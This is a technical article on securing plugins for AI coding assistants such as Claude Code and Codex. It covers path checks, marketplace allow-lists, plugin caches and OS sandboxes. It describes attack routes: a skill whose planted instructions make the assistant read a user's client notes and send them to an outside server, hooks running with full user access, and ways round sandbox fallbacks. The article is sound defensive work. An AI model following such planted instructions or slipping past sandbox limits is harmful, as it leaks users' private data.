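These results are a poor guide to current models because GPT-3.5 and the Copilot modes in the test are several generations old. The ban on outside libraries also made the task harder, because a well-maintained file server library would normally handle the path. Akhoundali and colleagues attribute the results to the many copies of the code in the models' training data. That is plausible, but they didn't examine the data. A model could also make the mistake because the unsafe version is the shortest one that works.

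A developer can test a containment check, whether a person or a model wrote it, with the six paths in the first table. The tests should also include a path whose last part is a link, a link to a missing file, and a few ordinary files that must still open. For an MCP server, the tests should send each path directly to the server as a tool argument. If a test has the model make the request, it can pass even when the check is broken, because the model may refuse or clean up the path before the server receives it.

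## Allow-lists for paths, sources and plugins

An allow-list defines what a program accepts, and the program refuses everything else. For plugins, it can restrict the form of paths, the sources of plugins, or which plugins and components may load. Suppose Ana's employer allows only the `acme-tools` marketplace. She installs `formatter` from it, and Claude Code accepts the path `./commands/deploy.md` in the plugin's manifest. The source and path rules have both worked, but neither checks the contents of `deploy.md`.

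### The form of a path

Claude Code requires component paths to start with `./`, so `commands/deploy.md` fails validation even though it names the same file as `./commands/deploy.md`. A path that starts with `./` can't be absolute on any operating system, so the rule excludes both `/etc/hosts` and `D:/keys.txt`. Microsoft's APM didn't enforce such a rule, and a manifest could therefore name Ana's client notes by their absolute path (CVE-2026-44641).

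The `./` prefix doesn't stop a path like `./../1.9.0/commands/deploy.md` from leaving the plugin root, so Claude Code also requires each component path to exist and to resolve inside that root. Anthropic states that if a path leads outside, the component doesn't load and the user sees an error in the `/plugin` screen. However, `mcpServers` also accepts the web address of a packaged server, so someone who reviews the plugin folder won't see that server's code.

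Plugin authors can check these rules with `claude plugin validate`, but the command and the loader don't always enforce the same rules. Before version 2.1.283, the command did not check the paths of output styles, language servers, monitors or themes. The command rejects plugin names that imitate Anthropic's own, but Claude Code still installs and loads plugins with those names. Ana's protection therefore depends on what the loader refuses, even when a plugin passes validation.

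In a Codex marketplace file, OpenAI requires `source.path` to start with `./` and stay inside the marketplace root, which can be broad. For a marketplace stored in a repository, the root is the whole repository, so the path can lead to any folder in it. For a personal marketplace, the root appears to be the user's home folder, because OpenAI's usual path for a personal plugin is `./.codex/plugins/<plugin-name>`. That is acceptable when the user writes the file, but the restriction would offer little protection if someone else could edit it.

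| | Claude Code | OpenAI's own settings | Agent Plugins 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of skills | `skills/`, plus folders named in the manifest | `skills/` in portable packages | `skills/` only |
| Location of hooks | Default file, plus any in the manifest | Default file, or those in the manifest instead | Not part of the format |
| Required start of a path | `./` | `./` | `./` for a bundled server program |
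| Boundary for component files | Plugin root | Plugin root | Plugin root, after resolving links |

### Fixed locations in Agent Plugins

OpenAI uses a portable format called Agent Plugins, which a committee from Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel published on 6 August 2026, according to Apache Magpie, a collection of 70 skills for running software projects. The format covers only skills and MCP servers. The manifest can't change their locations, `skills/` and `mcp.json`, so an attacker can't use it to point to a component elsewhere.

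If an author adds a `skills` field anyway, the Agent Plugins specification requires the assistant to report the field, ignore it and continue loading. Magpie's guide calls such a field a fatal error. Either way, the assistant never follows the path in that field.

The specification also requires assistants to resolve links before they discover, read or run any file from the package. Links may point elsewhere in the plugin but not outside it. This requirement is broader than Anthropic's written rule, which covers the component paths that a manifest declares.

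When a check fails, the assistant discards as little as possible. For example, if one skill's `SKILL.md` is a link to a file outside the plugin, the assistant skips that skill and loads the rest. This is meant to keep plugins usable when one part fails, which makes sense for a server that is temporarily down. It makes less sense for a path that leaves the package, which may be a sign of a hostile author, so an installer could reasonably refuse the whole plugin.

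The specification also contains several smaller security rules:

- A plugin's name may contain only lowercase letters, digits, hyphens and single periods, and must start and end with a letter or digit. This excludes `..`, the folder name that caused trouble in OpenClaw.
- The command that starts a server must be a single program name or a path beginning with `./`, not a line of shell code.
- A server starts in the plugin root unless its configuration names another folder, which must be inside the plugin or its private data folder.
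- Remote servers must use HTTPS unless they run on the same machine, and plugins must not contain passwords or other secrets.

A bare program name still has the weakness Kupchik described, but a plugin that includes its own program can avoid it by using a path such as `./bin/server`.

These rules cover only the package's own files. According to the specification, they "do not sandbox a plugin subprocess or restrict paths supplied at runtime". Assistants must also treat a server's arguments as plain text, so `/home/ana/notes` is a valid argument and the server may open that folder. Google's *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more* confirms that the format has no permission model or installation mechanism. An assistant can therefore fully follow the specification and still run a plugin with all of Ana's access.

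Fixed locations also leave out components that some plugins need. Hooks and other extras go in a folder reserved for one assistant. For Copilot this is `com.github.copilot/`, which other assistants ignore, according to GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026). Magpie has a hook that prompts users to finish an upgrade, but it doesn't run in VS Code, so VS Code users have to remember the step themselves.

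Older manifests are also still in use. Magpie includes five, because in August 2026 no single manifest worked in every assistant. Claude Code reads `.claude-plugin/plugin.json`, where an author can still declare component paths. A reviewer who reads only the portable manifest could therefore approve a plugin without seeing the paths Claude Code will use.

### Copying a plugin into a cache

Claude Code copies most marketplace plugins into its cache, which Anthropic says is "for security and verification purposes". If someone changes the marketplace's files, users keep the version they installed until the plugin updates. They can also inspect the files that will load.

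Copying a plugin doesn't limit what its programs can open once they run, and the assistant still has to check that each path stays inside the copy.

The main drawback is that plugins can't easily share files. Suppose `formatter` and a second plugin, `linter`, both use a folder called `shared-utils` next to them in the marketplace. Claude Code copies only the plugin's own folder, so `../shared-utils` doesn't reach the shared folder from the cache. Developers could put a copy in each plugin, but they would have to keep the copies identical. Anthropic recommends symbolic links instead.

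Magpie offers all 70 of its skills as one plugin and also as ten smaller plugins, whose skill folders link to a shared `skills/` tree outside the plugins' own roots. Because skill descriptions stay in the model's context, the full plugin adds about 21,700 tokens (the units of text a model processes) to every session, while the security plugin adds about 3,900.

Agent Plugins forbids those links, so Magpie offers only the full plugin in that format. Someone who wants just the security skills has to install the full plugin, which contains more than five times as much text. Magpie rejected committing separate copies because they would become inconsistent, but suggests it could generate the copies for each release. That seems the best solution, since the maintainers would still edit one version and users would receive ordinary files.

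Claude Code doesn't copy plugins stored in a local marketplace, so an assistant that follows planted instructions could edit the files that will load next. Codex takes the more cautious approach of copying even local plugins into its cache and loading them from there.

### Which links Claude Code follows

Claude Code follows links from a plugin to other folders in the same marketplace. Anthropic recommends such links for sharing files, and Magpie's smaller plugins depend on them. Magpie reports that in tests on macOS, the links still resolved after Claude Code cloned the marketplace from GitHub, and one of the smaller plugins loaded from a local marketplace.

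Neither test shows what ends up in the cache, because the first covers the marketplace clone and the second probably skipped the copy. The cache could contain an ordinary copy of the shared skill, which would stay the same until the plugin updates. It could instead contain a link back to the marketplace, which could expose Ana to changes in the shared folder as soon as the marketplace refreshes.

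Claude Code's cache can also contain links. When a plugin's source is a local command, Claude Code can load the plugin through links to the folder the command produces instead of copying the files. Developers can also link a working copy of a plugin into the cache, and Claude Code won't delete that link when it removes old versions. In both cases the cache path looks like an installed copy, but the files are elsewhere and may change at any time.

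A link to `/home/ana/notes` would be more dangerous. Magpie's tests don't cover links that leave the marketplace, and Anthropic's rule for component paths doesn't settle whether they are allowed, because a link inside the default `skills/` folder needs no path in the manifest. If an installer replaced such a link with the contents of Ana's notes, a later check would miss the leak, as happened with APM.

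An administrator can safely test whether a plugin's links can reach files outside its marketplace by putting a harmless text file outside a test marketplace, linking to it from a plugin, installing the plugin and searching the cache for the text. The test should use a hosted marketplace, because an assistant may not copy plugins from a local one into the cache. An assistant that allows links for sharing files should accept targets elsewhere in the same marketplace and refuse targets outside it.

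Refusing every link is safer but causes problems for developers. A reply in the Cursor forum thread *Local Plugins Symlink on Windows Doesn't Work* confirms that Cursor's local plugin loader skipped linked folders. Cursor's documentation had recommended those links.

### Restricting the marketplaces

In Claude Code, administrators can use `strictKnownMarketplaces` to restrict which marketplaces their users may install plugins from. It is a managed setting, so the organisation controls it. Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* ranks managed settings above command-line options and project files, so a repository can't loosen the restriction.

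Claude Code users can add any plugin marketplace unless an administrator sets an allow-list, according to *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml*, a guide from the security company PromptArmor. An empty list blocks every marketplace. Claude Code checks the list when a user adds a marketplace and whenever it installs, refreshes or updates plugins, so a marketplace added before the policy existed can't supply new files unless it is on the list.

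PromptArmor does not include loading an already installed plugin among those checks, so an administrator who introduces a list should also look for plugins that users installed earlier. They should also test the `--plugin-dir` and `--plugin-url` options, because these don't use a marketplace.

A separate setting, `blockedMarketplaces`, lists sources to refuse, and Claude Code checks it before downloading anything. It can block a marketplace known to be hostile, but its owner can publish the same plugins at another address. An allow-list would block the new address too.

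In June 2026, GitHub released a public preview of a setting with the same name, `strictKnownMarketplaces`, for Copilot CLI and VS Code (GitHub, 2026). GitHub describes it as "removing the risk of users installing untrusted plugins", which is true only if the administrator can trust every plugin in the listed marketplaces, including plugins added later.

The list has to identify a marketplace by its source, because names are not unique. If Ana adds a second marketplace called `acme-tools`, Claude Code replaces the first one. Anthropic reserves 16 names for its official marketplaces and blocks obvious imitations, but it can't do this for every company. Since version 2.1.205, Claude Code has checked the reserved names each time it loads a marketplace. Earlier versions kept loading marketplaces that users had already registered under a reserved name.

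Atlan, which distributes its own Claude Code plugins, tells administrators to write a marketplace's source identically in the allow-list and in the setting that adds the marketplace. If only one entry includes a version tag, Atlan treats the mismatch as a configuration error, not as a partial restriction.

Plugins in an approved marketplace can come from different places, so the administrator is also trusting whoever edits the catalogue to choose their sources. The catalogue's owner can also change a plugin through its marketplace entry. By default, the entry can add commands, agents and skills, and its hooks for an event replace the plugin's own hooks for that event. Reviewers should therefore read the marketplace entry together with the plugin's files.

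### Restricting plugins and components

OpenAI excludes plugins with hooks from its public directory. It also asks plugin authors to submit their MCP server as a remote HTTPS address, and those who can't must contact OpenAI about local support. A typical public plugin therefore runs no automatic hooks or server process on Ana's machine. It may still contain scripts in a skill's folder, which the model can run if the session allows it.

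Excluding hooks also keeps out useful plugins. If `formatter` needs a hook to tidy each file after an edit, its author can't list it publicly. Ana would have to install it manually, without OpenAI's review, and decide for herself whether to trust the hook. With a remote server, Ana's requests leave her machine, and the operator can change the server's code without releasing a new plugin.

Codex lets users restrict an installed plugin's MCP tools. For example, `enabled_tools = ["search"]` allows only the `search` tool from a server. If an update adds a tool that deletes files, that tool should stay unavailable until the user adds it to the list. This setting doesn't limit the files that the server process can open.

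Claude Code plugins can define agents, but those agents can't set their own hooks, MCP servers or permission mode. The limit on permission mode is the most useful, because it stops an agent file from controlling when Claude Code asks for approval. The limit on hooks is less useful, since the same plugin can declare hooks elsewhere.

### Folder trust as an allow-list

When a user trusts a project folder, they accept its settings as well as its source code. In Codex, a trusted repository can include a marketplace file and a `.codex/config.toml` file that enables a plugin from that marketplace. Claude Code also reads the list of enabled plugins from project settings.

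In Codex, a trusted project's settings override the organisation's defaults but not its enforced requirements. If an administrator disables a plugin only by default, a trusted project's settings can enable it again.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code stores trust for each project in `~/.claude.json`. Suppose Ana trusts `/home/ana/shop` on Monday, and on Friday she pulls a colleague's change that enables another plugin. The folder is still trusted, although she has never seen the new setting. Her employer's marketplace list can limit where the plugin comes from, and Codex would still prompt her before running the plugin's hooks, but neither control covers the content of the plugin's skills.

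Trusting folders one at a time is still worthwhile because it lets Ana open a stranger's repository without accepting its settings, as long as she declines the prompt. She should avoid trusting a parent folder that also holds downloads, because the decision may then cover files from many people.

### When something on the list changes

Most allow-lists name a location or an identifier, and the content it refers to can change. The table shows how this can happen without anyone editing the list.

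| Accepted item | What can change | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A marketplace at a git tag | The catalogue, if its owner moves the tag | Host a reviewed copy that the administrator controls |
| A plugin with no commit hash | Its files, at the next install or update | Pin a full commit hash and verify it after checkout |
| An npm version range such as `^1.2.0` | The release that the assistant installs | Specify one exact version |
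| A plugin that a local command produces | The whole folder, in each new session | Don't allow this type of source |
| A remote MCP server | Its code and the tools it offers | Limit its tools and require approval for calls |
| A trusted project folder | Any file, after the next pull | Review settings and plugin files before starting a session |

The marketplace row is awkward for administrators because Claude Code accepts a commit hash for a plugin but only a branch or tag for a git marketplace. Even if every plugin in the catalogue has a hash, the marketplace owner can change the hashes later. Plugin4Shell showed that the assistant also has to check the hash.

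Version numbers can also delay a repair, because if a plugin declares a version, Claude Code installs an update only when that version changes. Suppose the owner of `acme-tools` discovers hostile code in `formatter` 2.1.0 and replaces the archive and its digest but leaves the version alone. New users get the repaired files, while Ana keeps the hostile copy in her cache. The owner has to release the repair as 2.1.1 to replace her copy. For plugins that an organisation distributes through Claude, turning off Skills removes all the synced skills and plugins from Claude Code, including the harmless ones.

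A plugin can also be malicious from the start without breaking any of these rules. A skill at `skills/format/SKILL.md` can contain instructions to read `/home/ana/notes/clients.md` and send its contents to an outside server. The skill is in its fixed location, the plugin came from an approved marketplace, and its commit hash matches. Only a reviewer who reads the instructions, or a limit on the files and network addresses available to the session, would stop it.

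## Running plugins in a sandbox

A path check controls which files a plugin loader accepts, but not what an accepted program does when it runs. Suppose Ana's `formatter` plugin has a hook that runs `scripts/format.js` after every edit. The hook file and the script are both inside the plugin root, so a path check in Claude Code would accept them. The script can still open `/home/ana/notes/clients.md`, because it runs under Ana's account and she can read that file. The plugin's MCP server has the same access, as do the language servers and monitors that a plugin can also declare.

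A sandbox limits the files, network and system calls a program can use, and enforces those limits from outside the program. It therefore blocks access to a forbidden file whether the request comes from a hostile hook, a server with a faulty path check, or a server that received a path planted by an attacker.

### How the system decides one request

A simple file policy has two sets: R, the files a program may read, and W, the files it may write. The system grants a request only if Ana's account and the policy both allow it:

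```text
read f:   Ana may read f    and   f is in R
write f:  Ana may write f   and   f is in W
```

A sandbox can therefore take access away but never add any. Suppose R contains the Node program that runs the script, the libraries Node needs, the plugin root and Ana's project, `/home/ana/shop`. The project contains a link, `docs`, that leads to `/home/ana/notes`. If the script tries to read `docs/clients.md`, this happens:

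1. Before the script starts, a launcher attaches the policy to the new process. The script can't remove the policy, and every program it starts inherits it.
2. The script asks the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open `/home/ana/shop/docs/clients.md`.
3. The kernel follows the link and arrives at `/home/ana/notes/clients.md`.
4. Ana's account may read that file, but it isn't in R.
5. The kernel returns an error in place of an open file. The script receives none of the contents and can only report the error, try something else or stop.

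As with `RESOLVE_BENEATH`, the kernel decides whether to allow access while opening the file, which rules out a race. The plugin's author also doesn't have to write a correct check. The sandbox doesn't block hard links already inside the project, or a file that the launcher opened earlier and passed to the script.

### Seatbelt, Landlock and bubblewrap

Seatbelt, which is part of macOS, takes a profile from a launcher, a list of rules for what the process may do. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Inside the Codex Sandbox* that Codex's profile denies everything by default, then allows terminals, basic system calls and writes to chosen folders. It keeps `.git` and `.codex` in those folders read-only. According to Anthropic, Seatbelt compares the resolved path with its rules, so a rule for `/tmp` has to name `/private/tmp`.

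Landlock, part of the Linux kernel since version 5.13, lets a program restrict itself before it starts untrusted code. The program gives the kernel a list of folders and the access allowed beneath each one. OpenOxide's *Platform Isolation*, a third-party reading of Codex's source code, shows a policy that makes the whole disk readable but only the project and `/dev/null` writable. Landlock rules can only grant access, so a launcher can't easily make a project writable while keeping one folder inside it read-only.

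bubblewrap, a separate Linux program, changes what the restricted program can see. It builds a private view of the file system from selected folders, some of them read-only, and starts the program there. If it leaves out `/home/ana/notes`, the `docs` link leads nowhere. To protect `.git` in a writable project, it mounts that folder again, read-only, on top of the project.

A mount can only cover a file that exists, so when a protected file doesn't exist yet, Claude Code creates an empty read-only placeholder and deletes it when the command ends. If the session ends unexpectedly before then, the placeholder stays and can stop Claude Code from saving its own settings (Anthropic).

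The three mechanisms return different errors, which helps when a developer has to work out why a plugin fails.

| | Seatbelt | Landlock | bubblewrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a file outside R | "Operation not permitted" | "Permission denied" | "No such file or directory", if the folder isn't mounted |
| Writing to a read-only file | "Operation not permitted" | "Permission denied" | "Read-only file system" |

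Linux sandboxes often add seccomp, a kernel filter for system calls. It can block a whole type of call, but it can't read the file path passed to a call, so it can't replace the file policy. Claude Code uses an optional seccomp filter to block Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to exchange data.

bubblewrap also depends on how the Linux system is set up. Ubuntu 24.04 and later block a kernel feature it needs, called user namespaces. OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives a command that lifts the restriction for the whole machine. Anthropic instead recommends a rule that exempts only bubblewrap, which is the better fix because every other program stays restricted.

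Codex can fall back on Landlock where bubblewrap doesn't work. On kernels too old for Landlock, the code that OpenOxide examined carries on with weaker isolation and gives no warning. OpenAI's *Permissions* says that Codex refuses policies with exceptions that the fallback can't enforce. Both may be right, since OpenOxide describes a simple policy and *Permissions* a detailed one, but anyone on an old kernel should test the sandbox before relying on it.

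### WebAssembly with WASI

WebAssembly is a portable format for compiled programs. A program in this format, called a module, can only compute in its own memory and call functions that its host, the runtime, has supplied, so it can't make system calls itself. WASI, the WebAssembly System Interface, is a standard set of host functions for files, clocks and similar services.

At start-up, the runtime gives the module handles to a set of open directories. To open a file, the module passes one of those handles and a path relative to it. If the runtime gives `formatter` only a handle to `/home/ana/shop`, the module can open `src/cart.js` under that handle, but it can't open Ana's notes because it has no handle to a directory that contains them. It can't use an absolute path instead, because WASI has no call that starts at the root of the disk.

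A native program in an operating-system sandbox can request any file on the machine, and the kernel blocks access to files outside the sandbox. A WASI module can only name paths relative to directories it has been given, so it can request a file outside them only through `..` or a symbolic link. The runtime has to block both routes, which moves the containment check from the plugin into the runtime. This is an improvement because one team can maintain the check for every plugin, but the check can still be wrong, as it is in WASI implementations that don't fully confine file access.

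The host can also undo the protection by supplying a powerful function, such as one that runs native programs. Those programs run outside the WebAssembly sandbox and have whatever access the host gives them.

### Compatibility and start-up cost

Operating-system sandboxes run existing programs unchanged, which is their main advantage for plugins. The `formatter` script needs Node, which works normally as long as the policy includes its files. Under WASI, the author would have to compile the formatter to WebAssembly or run it in a precompiled JavaScript engine. WASI also has no standard function for starting another program, so a hook that calls `git` would need rewriting.

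Security researchers also have to choose how to sandbox the servers they test. Huang and colleagues report that an earlier tool, MCP-SandboxScan, ran its tests in WebAssembly with WASI. They used ordinary runtimes with Seatbelt instead, which let them test servers that reach files through native libraries.

Some programs fail in an operating-system sandbox. Anthropic lists Docker and the file watcher watchman as incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox. Most database drivers can't connect, because they don't use the proxy that carries all permitted network traffic. On macOS, git can't use SSH remotes, and command-line tools written in Go, such as GitHub's `gh`, may fail to verify secure connections.

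When a command fails in the sandbox, the developer is tempted to exempt it. Claude Code can run chosen commands outside the sandbox, but Anthropic warns that exempting `docker compose` permits more than it appears to. That command reads its instructions from a project file, which the model can edit first. Changing the policy to allow access to one more folder or network host is usually safer than exempting the whole program.

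No one has published a count of how many plugins would break. The sandbox replays by Huang and colleagues can't provide one because the researchers kept only cases in which an ordinary request had succeeded.

Neither vendor's sandboxing guide gives start-up times, so we can only compare the kind of work each sandbox does at start-up. Anthropic says its runtime avoids "the overhead of spinning up and managing a container". Seatbelt and bubblewrap prepare a policy and then start an ordinary program. A WebAssembly runtime has to load and usually compile the module, although it can keep the compiled copy. A virtual machine has to start its own kernel.

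How much the sandbox's startup delay matters also depends on the component. An MCP server normally starts once per session, so even a slow start may be tolerable. The `formatter` hook starts after every edit, and Ana would notice a half-second delay. She can measure the delay by timing the hook on the same file with and without the sandbox.

### Why a separate process isn't enough

An MCP server that runs in a separate process has its own memory, so a crash in the server does not bring down the assistant. But Huang and colleagues point out that process isolation alone does not restrict the server's access to files.

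VS Code, for example, runs most extensions in a separate process called the extension host. An extension can crash there without crashing the editor, but it can still read any file the editor can.

The editor Zed runs extensions as WebAssembly modules. A module can run in the same process as its host and still access only the files the host provides. However, many Zed extensions add a language server, which Zed starts as a native program. WebAssembly confines only the small extension module, so the larger server program needs its own sandbox.

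A container runs a plugin in a separate process with a private view of the disk, so its protection depends on which folders the developer mounts. If the developer mounts their whole home folder to save time, the plugin can read the notes they keep there.

### What Claude Code and Codex confine

Both assistants have a sandbox for the shell commands the model runs, but neither vendor's documentation describes a sandbox that covers a plugin's hooks and local MCP servers by default.

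| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | Confined only after the user turns the sandbox on | Confined by default |
| Built-in file tools | Permission rules, outside the sandbox | Workspace limits, with approval for edits outside |
| Plugin hooks | Run with the user's full access | Run after a trust review, with the permissions of the Codex process |
| Local MCP servers | Run with the user's full access | Outside permission profiles, under separate controls |
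| Native Windows | No sandbox | Has a sandbox, with a weaker fallback mode |

The Claude Code column comes from Anthropic, which also lists monitors and language servers among the programs that run unconfined. A rule that stops sandboxed commands from reading a file doesn't stop Claude Code's own Read tool, so Ana would need a permission rule as well.

A script's access therefore depends more on how it is started than on what it contains. If a skill's instructions include running `scripts/format.js`, Claude Code runs it as a shell command, inside the sandbox if Ana has turned it on. If a hook runs the same file, the script has full access to her account.

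Most of the Codex entries come from OpenAI's documentation. The entry on hook permissions is weaker evidence because it comes from a third-party article, *Async Hooks and MCP Tool Hooks in Codex CLI v0.148.0* (Vaughan, 2026). OpenAI's *Hooks* explains the trust review, in which Codex stores a hash of the exact hook definition and skips the hook if the definition changes. A definition might just name a script, so a reviewer should read the script too.

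Codex starts a local MCP server as an ordinary process from a command, according to OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol*. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always asks for approval before a tool call labeled destructive. This protects users from accidents when a server labels its tools correctly, but a malicious server can omit the label. Administrators should assume that a local server can open anything the user can.

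The shell sandboxes also have weak defaults. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands write only to the working directories and a temporary folder, but it lets them read nearly the whole computer, including credential files, and has no built-in list of credentials to hide. A shell command could therefore read Ana's notes with the sandbox on, though it would have trouble sending them anywhere directly because no network hosts are permitted by default.

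If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, perhaps because bubblewrap is missing, commands run without it unless the user has set `failIfUnavailable`. The model may also request to retry a failed command outside the sandbox. If the user has a rule that always allows `curl`, that rule also approves a `curl` retry without a prompt. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false turns these retries off. Codex is stricter, since it refuses to run a command under a policy that Seatbelt can't enforce.

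Because of these fallbacks, Ana should test the sandbox. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to create a harmless file in the home folder, which should fail if the sandbox is working. Typing the command at Claude Code's `!` prompt does not test the sandbox, because commands entered there usually run outside it.

### A policy for the formatting plugin

A formatter needs to read source files and its own settings, and write the tidied source back. It has no need for the network. Ana's policy could be:

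```text
read:     Node and the system libraries it needs
          /home/ana/.claude/plugins/cache/acme-tools/formatter/2.1.0
          /home/ana/shop
write:    /home/ana/shop/src
          a new temporary folder for each run
deny:     /home/ana/shop/.env
network:  none, including local sockets
```

The rule for the `.env` file, which holds the shop's passwords, overrides the broader permission to read the project. The plugin's folder is read-only, so the script can't rewrite its own hook.

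| Attempt by the plugin | Result |
|---|---|
| Tidy `src/cart.js` | Works |
| Read `/home/ana/notes/clients.md`, directly or through a link | Fails |
| Read `.env` | Fails |
| Read a password that someone typed into `src/config.js` | Works |
| Add a command to `.git/hooks` or `~/.zshrc` | Fails |
| Add hostile code to `src/cart.js` | Works |
| Send a file to an outside server | Fails |

Claude Code's shell sandbox doesn't cover the plugin's hook or server, so it can't apply this policy to them. Anthropic offers the same technology as a separate program, the sandbox runtime, which is still a research preview. According to Anthropic, the runtime's `srt` command can wrap either a single MCP server or all of Claude Code.

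Wrapping only the plugin gives the tightest policy but takes more work. The plugin's files contain the commands that start its hook and server, and Ana would have to put `srt` in front of each one. The next update would overwrite her edits. Plugin authors could add `srt` themselves, but a hostile author wouldn't.

Running all of Claude Code in a sandbox covers every plugin, including ones Ana adds later, without requiring support from the plugins. But a single policy must then allow everything the session needs. Claude Code must reach Anthropic's servers and write to its settings in `~/.claude`, so the formatter gets those permissions too. Sandboxing everything is still the better choice for most people, because it doesn't depend on finding every command a plugin might start.

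Codex users can write nearly the same policy as a permission profile, which supports read, write and deny rules for individual paths. According to *Codex CLI Split Permissions* (Vaughan, 2026), the older settings could add writable folders but not make exceptions inside them. A profile would confine the formatter when the model runs it as a shell command, but would not confine its MCP server. If any loaded configuration file still contains the older `sandbox_mode` setting, Codex uses the old settings and ignores the profile (OpenAI).

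### What the policy leaves open

If the policy lets a plugin read `src/config.js`, the plugin can also read any password in that file. Blocking the network doesn't fully contain the password, because the plugin's server can still return it to the model as a tool result. Anthropic notes that a sandbox doesn't change what Claude Code sends to the model provider.

Deny rules protect only secrets whose location the developer can predict. In Codex, `**/*.env` covers files with that ending throughout a project, but on Linux and Windows, Codex looks for matches before the sandbox starts. With a search depth of three, it could miss a file in a deeper folder. Keeping secrets out of the project is more reliable.

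Claude Code can give shell commands a placeholder in place of a password they need. Its network proxy replaces the placeholder with the real value in requests to permitted hosts, so the command never holds the password. This works for passwords in environment variables and, on Linux, in files. On macOS, Claude Code blocks the file instead.

Writable files are the other large gap, because Ana will run the code in `src` outside the sandbox, where hostile code in `cart.js` would have her full access. OpenAI gives the same warning about build steps and package scripts. Ana can reduce the risk by reading the changes in git before she runs anything. This is easier for a formatter than for most tools, since its edits should change only spacing and layout.

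Configuration needs stricter rules because an assistant may load it without further action from the user. Claude Code's shell sandbox blocks writes to its settings, skills and hooks, even if the user has made the surrounding folder writable. Codex keeps `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` read-only by default. The sandbox runtime blocks writes to the most dangerous files in the project, such as `.mcp.json`, but has to leave parts of `~/.claude` writable for Claude Code to work. A plugin could save a hook there that runs unsandboxed the next time Claude Code starts normally, so Anthropic tells users to deny writes to any remaining configuration files.

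On Linux, the runtime builds its list of blocked files only once, at launch, so the list doesn't include the git hooks of a repository cloned later in the session. On macOS, the runtime checks each write as it happens, so it covers the new repository too.

A trusted repository's project settings can exempt commands from Claude Code's shell sandbox, unless an administrator requires the sandbox or the user has locked the relevant setting. Ana should therefore check those settings for `excludedCommands` before she relies on the sandbox.

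The formatter's policy blocks all network access, but many plugins need some. A plugin that is allowed to contact `github.com`, for example, can upload Ana's files to a repository that the attacker controls. Claude Code's proxy normally checks only the host name that a program gives and doesn't read the encrypted traffic, so a program may be able to disguise its real destination. Access to a local socket can be even more dangerous. A program that can use Docker's socket, for instance, effectively controls the host machine.

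Anthropic argues that file and network limits are effective only together. A program with unrestricted network access can send out any file it can read, and one that can write anywhere can change the system to gain network access. Claude Code has a setting that turns off the file limits but keeps the network limits, and Anthropic recommends it only when the user trusts that the work won't extend its own access.

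Finally, the confined program could escape through a bug in the sandbox, the code that prepares the policy, or the kernel, which it shares with everything else on Ana's machine. Installing updates promptly is the main defence. Codex runs the first `bwrap` (bubblewrap's command) that it finds on the PATH (OpenAI), so that program should be in a folder that only an administrator can change.

A virtual machine has its own kernel instead of sharing the host's, but it protects only what the developer keeps out of it. To try a stranger's plugin, Ana could use a virtual machine that holds a copy of the project and no passwords.
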